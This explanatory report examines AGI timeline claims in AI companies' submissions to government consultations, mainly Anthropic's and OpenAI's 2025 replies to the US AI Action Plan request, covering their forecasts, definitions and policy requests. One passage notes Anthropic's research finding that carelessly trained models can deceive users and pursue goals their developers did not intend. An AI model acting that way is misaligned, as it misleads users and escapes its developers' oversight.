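# AGI timeline claims in AI companies' submissions to government consultations

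## Government consultations and how to read a forecast in one

Governments drafting policy on artificial intelligence (AI) often ask the public for written comments first. Respondents include frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each company's reply, or submission, is a formal document setting out its recommendations to the government. Some submissions also contain a timeline claim, which is a statement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI of a similar level, will arrive.

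Many of these documents date from early 2025, when the White House collected comments for its AI Action Plan. Companies have also written to other US agencies, to UK ministries and parliamentary committees, and to the European Commission. Governments' obligations to respondents vary by procedure, which affects how far anyone can later trace a company's words into policy.

### Requests for information and rulemaking

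A request for information (RFI) is a US agency's open call for written comments. According to *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), agencies generally issue an RFI while they are still deciding whether and how to act. An agency that already has a few options in mind tends to publish an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking" instead. ACUS also advises agencies, without binding them, to read the comments and, if they go on to propose a rule, to explain how the comments influenced it.

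Agencies make binding regulations through a stricter process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), an agency gives notice of a proposed rule, lets interested people submit data, views or arguments, considers them, and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The comment period typically lasts at least 30 days, and agencies publish their responses to comments with the final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. A court can strike down the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step.

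An agency's duty to reply to comments is less obvious than its duty to consider them. Levin (2025) points out in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that section 553 does not explicitly require agencies to answer comments. For decades, courts treated the failure to answer a serious comment as a sign of arbitrary decision-making. Then, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described responding to significant comments as something the Act itself requires.

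A company that comments on a proposed rule may have grounds to sue if the agency ignores a serious point, but a company that answers an RFI has no comparable grounds. Section 553 also exempts "general statements of policy" from notice and comment, and a White House action plan is much closer to such a statement than to a regulation.

### Consultations in the UK and the EU

Some UK consultations call for evidence on a topic, while others seek views on the details of a policy, according to a Cabinet Office answer to Parliament that appears on the site Parallel Parliament. Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018*, departments should consult while a policy is still taking shape, then state how many responses they received and how those responses informed the policy. They should publish this information within 12 weeks or explain the delay.

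The principles have no legal force, though judges have rules of their own. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists four, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case:

- the public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
- it must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently;
- it must allow enough time;
- it must conscientiously take the results into account.

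The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that courts have also held voluntary consultations to a standard of fairness. In principle, then, a company that responds to a UK consultation can expect a fuller answer than one that responds to a US request for information.

The UK government may be moving towards consulting less often. In March 2026, its press release *Ministers rip up consultation culture* announced a higher bar for putting new consultation requirements into legislation. In September, senior ministers wrote to all their colleagues on the same theme. *Can Ministers deliver their 'Simplification and Agency' agenda?* (2026), on the specialist blog Consultation Guru, interprets the letter as restating the existing position that there is no general duty to consult. A few days later, the Cabinet Office's *'Box-ticking' consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* (2026) announced a direction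 to every Secretary of State to end unnecessary consultations.

A parliamentary call for evidence comes from a select committee, a cross-party group of members of the Commons or the Lords, rather than from a ministry. The committee opens an inquiry, publishes its questions and invites written evidence. It may then question witnesses in person. It writes a report with recommendations, and by convention the government replies, usually within two months. A company giving evidence is therefore writing for people who scrutinise policy, and any influence it has on ministers is indirect. Parliament also has more freedom than a ministry in how it consults. The Consultation Institute notes that it does not face the same consultation requirements as other public bodies.

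In the European Union, the usual counterpart is a call for evidence from the European Commission, the body that proposes EU law. The Commission publishes a short paper describing a problem and the approaches it is considering, and takes comments online, usually for four weeks. It often runs a longer public consultation at the same time, with a questionnaire. Tick-box questions leave little room for an unrequested forecast, but companies can usually attach a position paper, where they are free to include one.

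### The AI Action Plan consultation

The American consultation began with *Executive Order 14179*, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave his science adviser, his adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to send him a plan for doing so.

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) followed on 6 February. The foundation issued it on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which ran the consultation with NITRD, the coordination office for federal computing research. Responses were due by 15 March. Each organisation could send only one, of at most 15 pages, and had to put its name on it.

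OSTP asked for the "highest priority policy actions" for the plan. It suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centres, energy, export controls, procurement and intellectual property, and encouraged people to propose concrete measures. It did not ask when AGI would arrive or what AI would be able to do by any given year, and the notice does not contain the term AGI. Because the list of topics was open-ended, companies could volunteer a forecast, but those that gave no date were not avoiding a question.

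The office's next RFI, on the national AI research strategy, came no closer to requesting an AGI timeline. The notice, which appears alongside NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), had a horizon of three to five years for federal research policy, not for the arrival of AGI. Officials also planned to draw on the Action Plan comments for the strategy, so one submission could inform both.

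Two of the conditions matter for anyone reading the replies now. Respondents had to declare that their document contained no confidential or business-proprietary information, so a developer with unpublished test results pointing to rapid progress could not use them unless it was willing to make them public. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution", which meant the plan could include a company's idea without identifying its source.

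OSTP promised to consider the comments but did not promise to answer them. In April the White House (2025) announced that it had published more than 10,000 comments and described the comment period as seven weeks long, although the deadline was only 37 days after the notice. NITRD's page gives the exact figure as 10,068, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. Companies wrote only a small share of these. *AI in every home*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counts some 755 responses from organisations of all kinds, including universities and non-profits, and more than 9,000 from individuals.

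The White House released the plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July 2025. It lists over 90 federal actions (Good Morning America, 2025). IAPP's analysts describe it as advisory and without the force of law, unlike the three executive orders released with it, which bind federal agencies. A recommendation that made it into the plan therefore became the administration's stated intention, but someone still had to carry it out.

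### AGI and other terms

AGI has no agreed definition. This report uses the term to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but much of that wording is open to interpretation. "People" might mean average adults or the leading specialists in each field, and "most" might mean just over half of all tasks or almost all of them. Companies interpret these points differently, and some use the term without defining it.

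Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which its 2025 submission defines in four parts, including ability at the level of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines. This definition is stricter than some definitions of AGI and perhaps looser than others, so a date for powerful AI can't be read directly as a date for AGI.

Timeline claims themselves come in two sorts. A dated claim names a year or a bounded period. An undated claim has such AI near or approaching and leaves the year out. Plenty of submissions contain no timeline claim of either sort. Three invented sentences show the difference:

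- Dated: "We expect AI that can do most office work by the end of 2030."
- Undated: "Human-level AI is approaching fast, and agencies should prepare now."
- Absent: "AI will make small firms more productive, and agencies should help them adopt it."

The last sentence confidently predicts the future, but it cannot count as a claim about when AGI will arrive because it mentions no particular level of capability. Some phrases are harder to classify as dated or undated. "Within five years" is dated because readers can count forward from the day of filing, while "in the coming years" is undated because it gives no end date.

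### Four questions to ask of a timeline claim

Two companies can both give 2030 as the date for AGI but expect very different things, if one means a system that answers exam questions and the other means one that runs a laboratory unaided. If a submission doesn't define AGI, its date is hard to check even after the year has passed.

A year in a forecast can mark either the earliest or the latest date for AGI. "By 2030" sets a latest date, while "as early as 2030" sets only an earliest one, so an arrival in 2045 would not contradict it. Both count as dated claims, but "as early as 2030" commits the company to much less.

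How firmly a company states a forecast depends mostly on the verb. A company that writes that AGI "will arrive by 2030" is wrong if 2030 ends without it. One that writes "expect" has judged that AGI is likely by then, and a miss counts against that judgement without quite refuting it. One that writes "could" has only called AGI possible by then, and later events are unlikely to prove it wrong. Conditions matter too, because a forecast that begins "if current trends continue" is partly a forecast about the trends.

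A company might support its AGI date with a measured trend, its own research or somebody else's forecast, or it might just assert the date. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect assertion. It examined 2,664 comments from 40 US consultations related to AI and counted the sources in each. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. About half of the business comments cited the firm's own material, a rate similar to that of other kinds of organisation.

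The business group in that study includes every kind of firm, and the researchers did not examine forecasts, so the finding is only weak evidence about frontier developers. A submission may also have few footnotes because the developer's best evidence about the pace of progress is internal, and the Action Plan RFI excluded confidential material.

### Why a filing differs from an interview

A consultation submission is a much better source than an interview with a chief executive for what a company was prepared to tell a government. The submission is made in the company's name, staff have had time to choose the words and probably to argue about them, and the text stays on a government website. In an interview, a chief executive can guess aloud, change their mind by the next week, and later say the guess was personal.

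A submission is also written to influence policy. The public could read the Action Plan submissions, but the companies wrote them for the administration and knew a good deal about its views. The RFI contained a complaint that the previous administration had imposed "burdensome government requirements" on AI developers. A company hoping for light regulation might see little to gain from telling the administration that human-level AI was two years away, while one seeking urgent spending on power plants or tighter export controls might see a lot to gain from saying so.

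Submissions that include timeline claims nearly always make recommendations too, and a near date makes a request for quick action more persuasive. The forecast may still be sincere, since a company may have reached it first and then based its recommendations on it. The text alone will rarely show which came first, but a reader can check whether the two are consistent, for instance whether a company that expects AGI in two years is asking for measures that would take effect by then.

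A submission that gives no forecast is harder to interpret. A company with 15 pages and no question about timing to answer could leave out a forecast because it lacked space, was being cautious, or had none. An executive's remark to a journalist in the same month may show that somebody senior had a date in mind, but not that the company gave that date to the government.

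## Anthropic's 2025 submission: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, included a forecast for powerful AI in its reply to the Action Plan RFI, although OSTP had not asked for one. The reply is dated 6 March 2025, nine days before the deadline, and uses ten of the fifteen pages allowed. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, described the company as one of the first in the technology industry to publish a proposal. The forecast is on the first two pages of the reply, and nearly everything after that is recommendations.

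### The definition of powerful AI

Anthropic gave powerful AI four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
- use of every interface open to a person working at a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet;
- independent reasoning through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, with questions to the user where necessary, as a very capable employee would;
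- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic sums up this definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase and the definition both come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. The essay lists six properties, but the filing leaves out two that help explain the word "country": developers could run millions of copies of the system at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or as a team.

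The definition in Amodei's essay also requires the system to do remote work better than the most capable people in the world, whereas the filing requires only that it can use the same tools. A single slow, expensive system with a Nobel laureate's abilities could therefore meet the filing's definition but not the essay's.

Neither version includes a test. In November 2025, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to supply one in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The group interpreted the essay's definition as AI that could do three kinds of work with little or no human help: AI research, the remote research work of a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

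Anthropic used the term "powerful AI" more loosely later in the filing. It wanted the government to be able to assess "any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic", and cited DeepSeek R1 as an example of why this was needed. R1 is a freely available Chinese model with abilities well below those of a Nobel Prize winner.

### How firm the timing statements are

Anthropic came back to timing throughout the filing:

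| Part of the filing | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | By 20 January 2029 |
| Definition | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | From late 2026, with no latest date |
| Model testing | "Dramatic capability advancements", particularly in areas bearing on biological weapons and cybersecurity | The next two to four years, so up to March 2029 |
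| Electricity | Training one frontier model will take about five gigawatts | By 2027 |
| Economy | Large-scale economic effects will probably start to become more visible | 2025 |
| Conclusion | Anthropic believes "extremely powerful AI technology will be developed during this Administration" | By 20 January 2029 |

Anthropic's submission gives late 2026 or 2027 as the earliest date for powerful AI. The claim commits Anthropic to very little because it includes both "could" and "as soon as", and the date range spans about fifteen months.

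The claim about the Administration is much stronger because it sets a latest date, less than four years after the filing, and Anthropic made it without a hedge in the introduction. In the conclusion, Anthropic added "we believe" and switched to "extremely powerful AI technology", which it did not define but presumably meant as the same thing.

The two claims are compatible, but they allow a wide range of probabilities, and Anthropic gave no percentages. Redwood Research guessed that the sentence about the Administration implied perhaps an 80% chance of powerful AI by January 2029, and thought that a chance of only 25% by early 2027 could still be consistent with it.

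The forecast of dramatic advances over two to four years names no level of capability, so it is not strictly a timeline claim.

### Where the date came from

Anthropic also published a summary of the submission on its website with a firmer forecast, in which the company expects that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission itself used "could" and "as soon as", and its range included all of 2027. The summary attributes the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*.

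Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" does not contain the submission's estimate of late 2026 or 2027. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. He acknowledged that many people doubt it will come soon and that some doubt it will ever come. He set the question aside and assumed a reasonably early arrival because his subject was the five to ten years afterwards.

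Amodei came closest to "late 2026" when he remarked that the medical advances he described might be complete seven to twelve years from the time of writing. Subtracting the five to ten years he allowed for those advances leaves two years, which points to about October 2026, but he called that timeline "aggressive".

Amodei was more definite by January 2025, when he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The web summary may be based on this essay but credit the wrong one. In February, Anthropic hedged again in its statement on the Paris AI summit, expecting a country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

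The March filing's latest date for powerful AI, January 2029, is up to two years earlier than the Paris statement's, and Anthropic did not explain the change. A presidential term is a natural timeframe to use in a letter to the White House, and using it made preparing for powerful AI this president's job, so Anthropic may have chosen it more to suit the addressee than because of any new evidence.

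People have since quoted the firmer wording as if it came from the filing. Redwood Research opened its post by quoting the web summary's sentence as what Anthropic had told OSTP, and explained the different versions only in a footnote. The "could" version is the right one for comparing companies' submissions because it is the one Anthropic filed.

Later statements worded the timeline differently. When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* described powerful AI as arriving "in the coming years", without giving a date. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported his new estimate as possibly within one to two years.

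### The evidence for the date

Anthropic based its date on "current research trajectories" but gave no data for them. It referred readers to *Machines of Loving Grace* for a fuller discussion. In that essay, Amodei mentions 2026 in one sentence and leaves the question of timing for another time.

Other parts of the filing contain better evidence that models were improving. In its own tests, Anthropic found "concerning improvements" in the capacity of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, to help with parts of biological weapons development. It checked this finding in voluntary exercises with the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. Anthropic also mentioned scaling laws, the finding that models get predictably better as developers train them with more computing power and data. It cited the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 in support of its forecast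 for the next two to four years. In the web summary, Anthropic added Claude Code, its programming agent, as a sign of growing autonomy.

This evidence suggests fast progress, but it does not show how far the models of early 2025 were from the level of Nobel Prize winners or how quickly they were closing the gap, so a reader could accept all of it and still not expect powerful AI until 2035. Five of the filing's seven footnotes cite publications by Anthropic or Amodei.

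Amodei had made a fuller argument in his January essay, but Anthropic did not include it in the filing, though it had room for five more pages. In the essay, he guessed that better methods were making training about four times as efficient each year, while companies kept spending more on it. He also wrote that developers had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks such as mathematics and coding, so companies could still make large gains by spending modest sums. He expected that building AI smarter than almost everyone would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

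### Testing, chips and laboratory security

Anthropic's clearest use of a forecast to support a request concerned government testing of models. The company introduced the subject by citing the dramatic advances it expected over two to four years, but did not mention late 2026 or 2027 there.

Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, and to build on its testing agreements with developers. Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with defence agencies, intelligence agencies and developers on national security evaluations and a protocol for running them. Testers would also need classified computing facilities and staff who understood both AI and national security. Anthropic set no deadline for these steps, which is a little odd given how soon it expected the dangerous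 capabilities.

Anthropic said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, but that officials first needed the means to gather and weigh that evidence. Its example was DeepSeek R1. Anthropic did not consider the model a direct threat, but in its early tests R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious.

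The proposals on export controls are more specific. One was to control the H20, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China and that existing rules did not cover. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which models do in large quantities during reinforcement learning. In July, after the administration had reversed its policy on H20 exports, Anthropic explained further that a chip's memory bandwidth, or how fast it can move data to and from memory, limits how much computing a model can do while working on a task, and that no chip made in China matched the H20's bandwidth.

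Two other proposals would have tightened the Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 limits on how many advanced chips many countries could buy. According to the Biden White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies faced no limits. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap.

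Anthropic valued an order of that size at about $40 million and considered it a smuggling risk. It wanted a lower threshold for Tier 2, the middle group of countries, but left the figure to the four members of the government's End-User Review Committee. The change could have affected many legitimate buyers, since most chip orders fell under the 1,700 threshold, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Anthropic accepted that any new figure would have to balance preventing smuggling against allowing trade.

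The other change would require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. The rule already provided for agreements of this kind, but as an incentive. According to Clifford Chance, a country could double its cap from 50,000 chips to 100,000 by signing one.

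Anthropic also asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, and recommended restricting exports of "certain model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model). It did not specify which weights.

The filing's section on export controls does not mention a year. Anthropic argued there that controls would slow rivals' development of powerful AI and help the United States keep its lead. In January, Amodei had also tied the case for controls to a date, an argument that the filing to OSTP left out. He wrote that if China could get millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI in 2026–2027, and China might take the lead by directing more of its resources to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have powerful AI to themselves for at least a while, and might turn that into a lasting advantage. On this argument,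 a near date makes export controls urgent because they have to work before powerful AI arrives.

The request for better laboratory security follows from the export controls. A thief who stole one frontier model would get the product of chips that the United States had refused to sell, so Anthropic warned that a single theft could undermine the whole system of controls. Its list of remedies is long:

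- classified and unclassified channels through which developers and intelligence agencies could share threat information;
- joint monitoring of adversaries' AI capabilities, including with the Five Eyes intelligence partners, and a higher priority for intelligence on their AI development;
- faster security clearances for people in the industry;
- NIST standards for the physical and digital security of AI computing clusters, and for confidential computing, which keeps model weights and user data encrypted even while a chip is processing them;
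- federal purchasing rules that reward suppliers with stronger security;
- a study by the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence of the security that highly agentic models, meaning those that act with little supervision, might need.

Anthropic supported these requests by pointing to the value of "the next generations" of models and gave no year for them either.

### Electricity, federal adoption and economic data

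Anthropic's electricity recommendation is the only one that includes a year. The company proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027, about a tenth of average US electricity use if the plants run continuously. It expected training a single frontier model to draw about five gigawatts by then, and several developers to be training models at once.

To reach the target, it recommended speeding up federal permits and transmission approvals, working with states and local governments to ease their permitting, using existing federal funds, and providing federal sites for power plants and data centres. It warned that developers might otherwise have to move abroad, where their models would be easier to steal or disrupt.

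The target year of 2027 falls within the forecast period for powerful AI, but Anthropic did not connect the two. It justified the target by citing the growth in training runs. Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) revised that projection, putting the five-gigawatt training run in 2028 and a two-gigawatt run in 2027. Anthropic also estimated there that the country would need at least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028.

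The later report also makes the original target look unrealistic. It estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre could take up to two years to build, so a developer would need its approvals by 2026 to open in 2028. Many of those approvals take years to get. By the same estimate, a site opening in 2027 would have needed its approvals in 2025, the year of the filing. Anthropic did not say whether the delay to the largest training runs had changed its expectations for powerful AI.

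Anthropic asked the federal government to adopt AI very broadly in its own work, but did not tie this request to any date. It proposed that officials identify every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work. The White House budget office would address funding shortages and purchasing obstacles, and the president's budget would include substantial AI acquisitions. Defence and intelligence agencies would use their existing powers to buy and develop AI faster, while a joint working group would propose changes to federal procurement rules.

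Civilian agencies would start with large programmes where the public would notice a difference, such as tax processing and veterans' healthcare. Anthropic justifies these proposals on productivity grounds, and most of its case would still apply if AI stopped improving.

The economic recommendations depend on how capable AI becomes. Anthropic expected powerful AI to "fundamentally transform our economy" and wanted the government to anticipate the change. It proposed adding questions about AI to two federal surveys, one of how Americans use their time and one of businesses. The business survey would also collect more detail on workers' tasks, in a form compatible with O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations. Under the proposal, the White House would track how investment in computing power relates to economic growth, and agencies would examine how AI might affect the tax base.

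In its heading for this part, Anthropic promises preparation for "major actions", but it proposes only gathering and analysing information. These measures also look slow given the forecast. If officials had added questions to an annual survey in 2026, they might have had one or two rounds of answers by the end of 2027.

### Risk as national security

Anthropic presented the dangers of powerful AI almost entirely as what other people might do with it. It cited weapon makers, chip smugglers, model thieves and the Chinese military. The first sentence of the filing is about strengthening American "dominance", the word President Trump had used in his executive order.

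Less than a month earlier, in the Paris statement, Anthropic had written about dangers from AI systems themselves. It mentioned that people could lose control of AI, and cited its own research showing that carelessly trained models can deceive users and pursue goals their developers did not intend. The nearest equivalent in the filing is the proposed study of highly agentic models, which would look at "control" as well as security.

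An automated account reposted Anthropic's web summary on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter complained that the recommendations were all about misuse and beating China. The commenter wanted Anthropic to admit that AI could cause harm by accident and that testing finished models would not be enough to prevent such harm.

Anthropic may have judged that this administration would listen to an argument about national security but not to one about accidents. Some of its requests would help with both, since a government institute that can test a model for weapons knowledge could also learn to test it for deception, but the company did not ask for deception testing.

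In its conclusion, Anthropic made a request outside the six areas, asking the administration to encourage AI companies to disclose more about how they develop, test and protect their models, and to move those companies towards a common disclosure standard. In July, Anthropic wrote that many of the AI Action Plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but that it would have liked the plan to do more on transparency.

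## OpenAI's 2025 submission: AGI approaching, with no year given

OpenAI replied to the Action Plan RFI on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic. The letter (Lehane, 2025), signed by the company's vice president for global affairs, is fifteen pages long, the maximum OSTP allowed. The first five pages make a general case about AGI, freedom and China, and the other ten contain the detailed recommendations.

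The term AGI appears four times, all in the first three pages of the submission. OpenAI wrote that the American AI sector "approaches" AGI, that innovation is about to scale up human ingenuity "as we approach AGI", that people should be free to benefit from AGI, and that AGI will create a "flywheel" of freedom, productivity and further innovation. It also said society was at the "doorstep" of a new era, the Intelligence Age, and credited the idea to an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

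OpenAI gives no date for any of these claims about AGI. "Approaches" sounds firmer than Anthropic's "could emerge", but it commits OpenAI to less, because a sector is approaching AGI whether it will get there in 2027 or 2050.

OpenAI didn't define AGI in the filing either, although it has long had a definition, which TIME gives as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

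On the same day, OpenAI (2025) published a web summary that leaves out the term AGI. In it, OpenAI wanted people to be free to benefit from "AI as it advances", where the filing referred to AGI. Anthropic, by contrast, had given a firmer forecast on its website than in its filing.

### The year 2030

OpenAI named 2030 twice, both times as China's target year. In its opening paragraph, it described the American sector as approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two pages later, it wrote that the CCP was determined to become the global leader by the same year. OpenAI gave no source for the date, which probably comes from the Chinese government's 2017 national AI plan.

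OpenAI had already described China as "fixated on seizing the lead by 2030" in its November 2024 infrastructure blueprint (OpenAI, 2024), and it repeated the date for a European audience in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025).

OpenAI's filing to the White House treats 2030 as a deadline for American policy. Its opening mentions AGI and 2030 so close together that a hurried reader could mistake the year for a forecast of AGI. OpenAI argues roughly that AGI is coming at some point, that the country that leads in AI will shape how people use it, and that China means to lead by 2030, so American policy has to work before then. This conclusion doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both accept the deadline, provided they take China's ambition seriously and think a lost lead would be hard to win back.

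This makes the claim harder to test than an ordinary forecast. If 2030 ends without AGI, OpenAI will not have been wrong. If China is still behind by then, the policies may have worked, or the threat may have been smaller than OpenAI suggested.

OpenAI also didn't explain what overtaking would mean. China could have the best model, the most users or the most computing power without having the other two. OpenAI's main evidence for a close race was DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning it rated as at best equal to that of several American models. OpenAI concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

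### The three scaling principles

OpenAI supported its claim of rapid progress with three "scaling principles". According to the company, a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. These resources include data and the computing power used for training and for inference, when the finished model works on an answer.

With a logarithm, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's intelligence score is the base-10 logarithm of its cost in dollars:

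| Cost of the model | Intelligence score | Extra cost of the latest point |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8 | – |
| $1 billion | 9 | $900 million |
| $10 billion | 10 | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | 11 | $90 billion |

Doubling the budget from $10 billion to $20 billion would raise the score by only about 0.3.

OpenAI argued that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", which would justify continued spending despite this relationship. If each extra point multiplied a model's value by ten, value would grow only as fast as cost. Under super-exponential growth, the multiplier rises, perhaps from ten to twenty to forty, so value grows faster than cost. OpenAI prefaced the claim with "we believe" and gave no figures.

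Even an exact relationship between resources and intelligence would not be enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because OpenAI gave no unit of intelligence and no score at which a model would count as AGI. A reader can work out that the next point will take ten times the resources of the last one, but not how many points remain before AGI.

OpenAI also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, it said the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than tenfold a year, which would be roughly 22-fold over those sixteen or so months. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, and lower prices have more to do with how widely people use AI than with when AGI arrives.

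The remaining principle, that improving a model takes less and less time, comes closest to a forecast. OpenAI wrote that AI was catching up with human intelligence at an increasing rate. It measured this by how long computers typically took to beat people at a new benchmark, or standard test, which it said had fallen from 20 years to five, and then to one or two. The company saw no reason for the advances to stop in the near future.

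If the pattern held, AI would beat people by 2027 on a typical benchmark introduced in early 2025. Readers can check that prediction more easily than the statement that the sector is approaching AGI. But OpenAI didn't name the benchmarks or say which people the computers had beaten. Researchers also tend to design new benchmarks to be just too hard for current models, so the shorter times may partly reflect the choice of tests. A model could also beat people on every existing benchmark and still fail at work that nobody has turned into a test, such as running a research project for a year.

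### Altman's essay and his public forecasts

The principles on resources and cost come almost word for word from *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay by Altman that OpenAI did not cite in the filing. Altman's third observation was the super-exponential value of intelligence. OpenAI moved it into the principle on resources and put the benchmark claim in its place. Altman wrote that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon, but OpenAI made the stronger claim in the filing that it saw no reason for the advances themselves to stop soon.

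In the essay, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" but loosely defined it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He said in a footnote that he did not intend to alter the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. According to TIME, that agreement meant Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for early investors. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to be careful about defining AGI in a letter to the government, though this may not be why it left the definition out.

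Altman gave no date for AGI in *Three Observations*, but he thought that by 2035 anyone should be able to draw on as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025.

Altman was more specific in a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025, where he predicted that AGI would "probably get developed" during President Trump's term, although he also called AGI "a very sloppy term". He gave Bloomberg a rough test, saying that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a remote employee to be a great software engineer (quoted in Keegan, 2025, *Altman: Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's time*). That month, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. On 20 January, he tried to quell rumours that it had already done so, writing in a post that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month (quoted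 in Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

In the essay that OpenAI linked to for the word "doorstep", Altman also wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was possible "in a few thousand days" (reported in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Two thousand days from the essay's publication in September 2024 would end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. OpenAI left this forecast out of the filing.

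Altman later told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things that people cannot, Fortune (2025) reported in September.

Altman's remarks are not part of the filing, but they show that the head of the company had a rough date in mind, which makes some explanations for the missing date less likely. The first page includes survey findings about American parents, so lack of space is also an unconvincing explanation. Anthropic had already told OSTP to expect powerful AI before the end of the presidential term, and Altman had told Bloomberg much the same about AGI. OpenAI may have seen little to gain from including a date in its filing, since the race with China already gave its requests some urgency.

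### State laws and exports

The first of OpenAI's five groups of recommendations concerned regulation. OpenAI wanted the federal government to offer AI companies a voluntary partnership, run by the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Companies could test their models in secure federal facilities and keep officials informed about risks and capabilities. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from some legal liability.

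That protection would include preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. OpenAI wanted participating companies to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, and cited SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of such rules. It complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills in 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, so the White House could not grant it alone.

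In an interview reported by Insurance Journal, Lehane said that part of the incentive for sharing models ought to be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". This was a considerable change from May 2023, when, according to Axios (2025), Altman asked Congress for an AI licensing agency and independent audits. By 2026, with no federal rules in place, OpenAI was lobbying for similar laws in one state after another, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism", according to Gizmodo.

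On exports, OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers of the Diffusion Rule but changing who belonged in each:

- Tier I would grow to include countries that commit to democratic AI principles and present a low risk of chip smuggling, and the rule's caps on computing power would go.
- Tier II would include only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III.
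- Tier III would remain closed to American AI and would consist of China and a small group of countries aligned with it.

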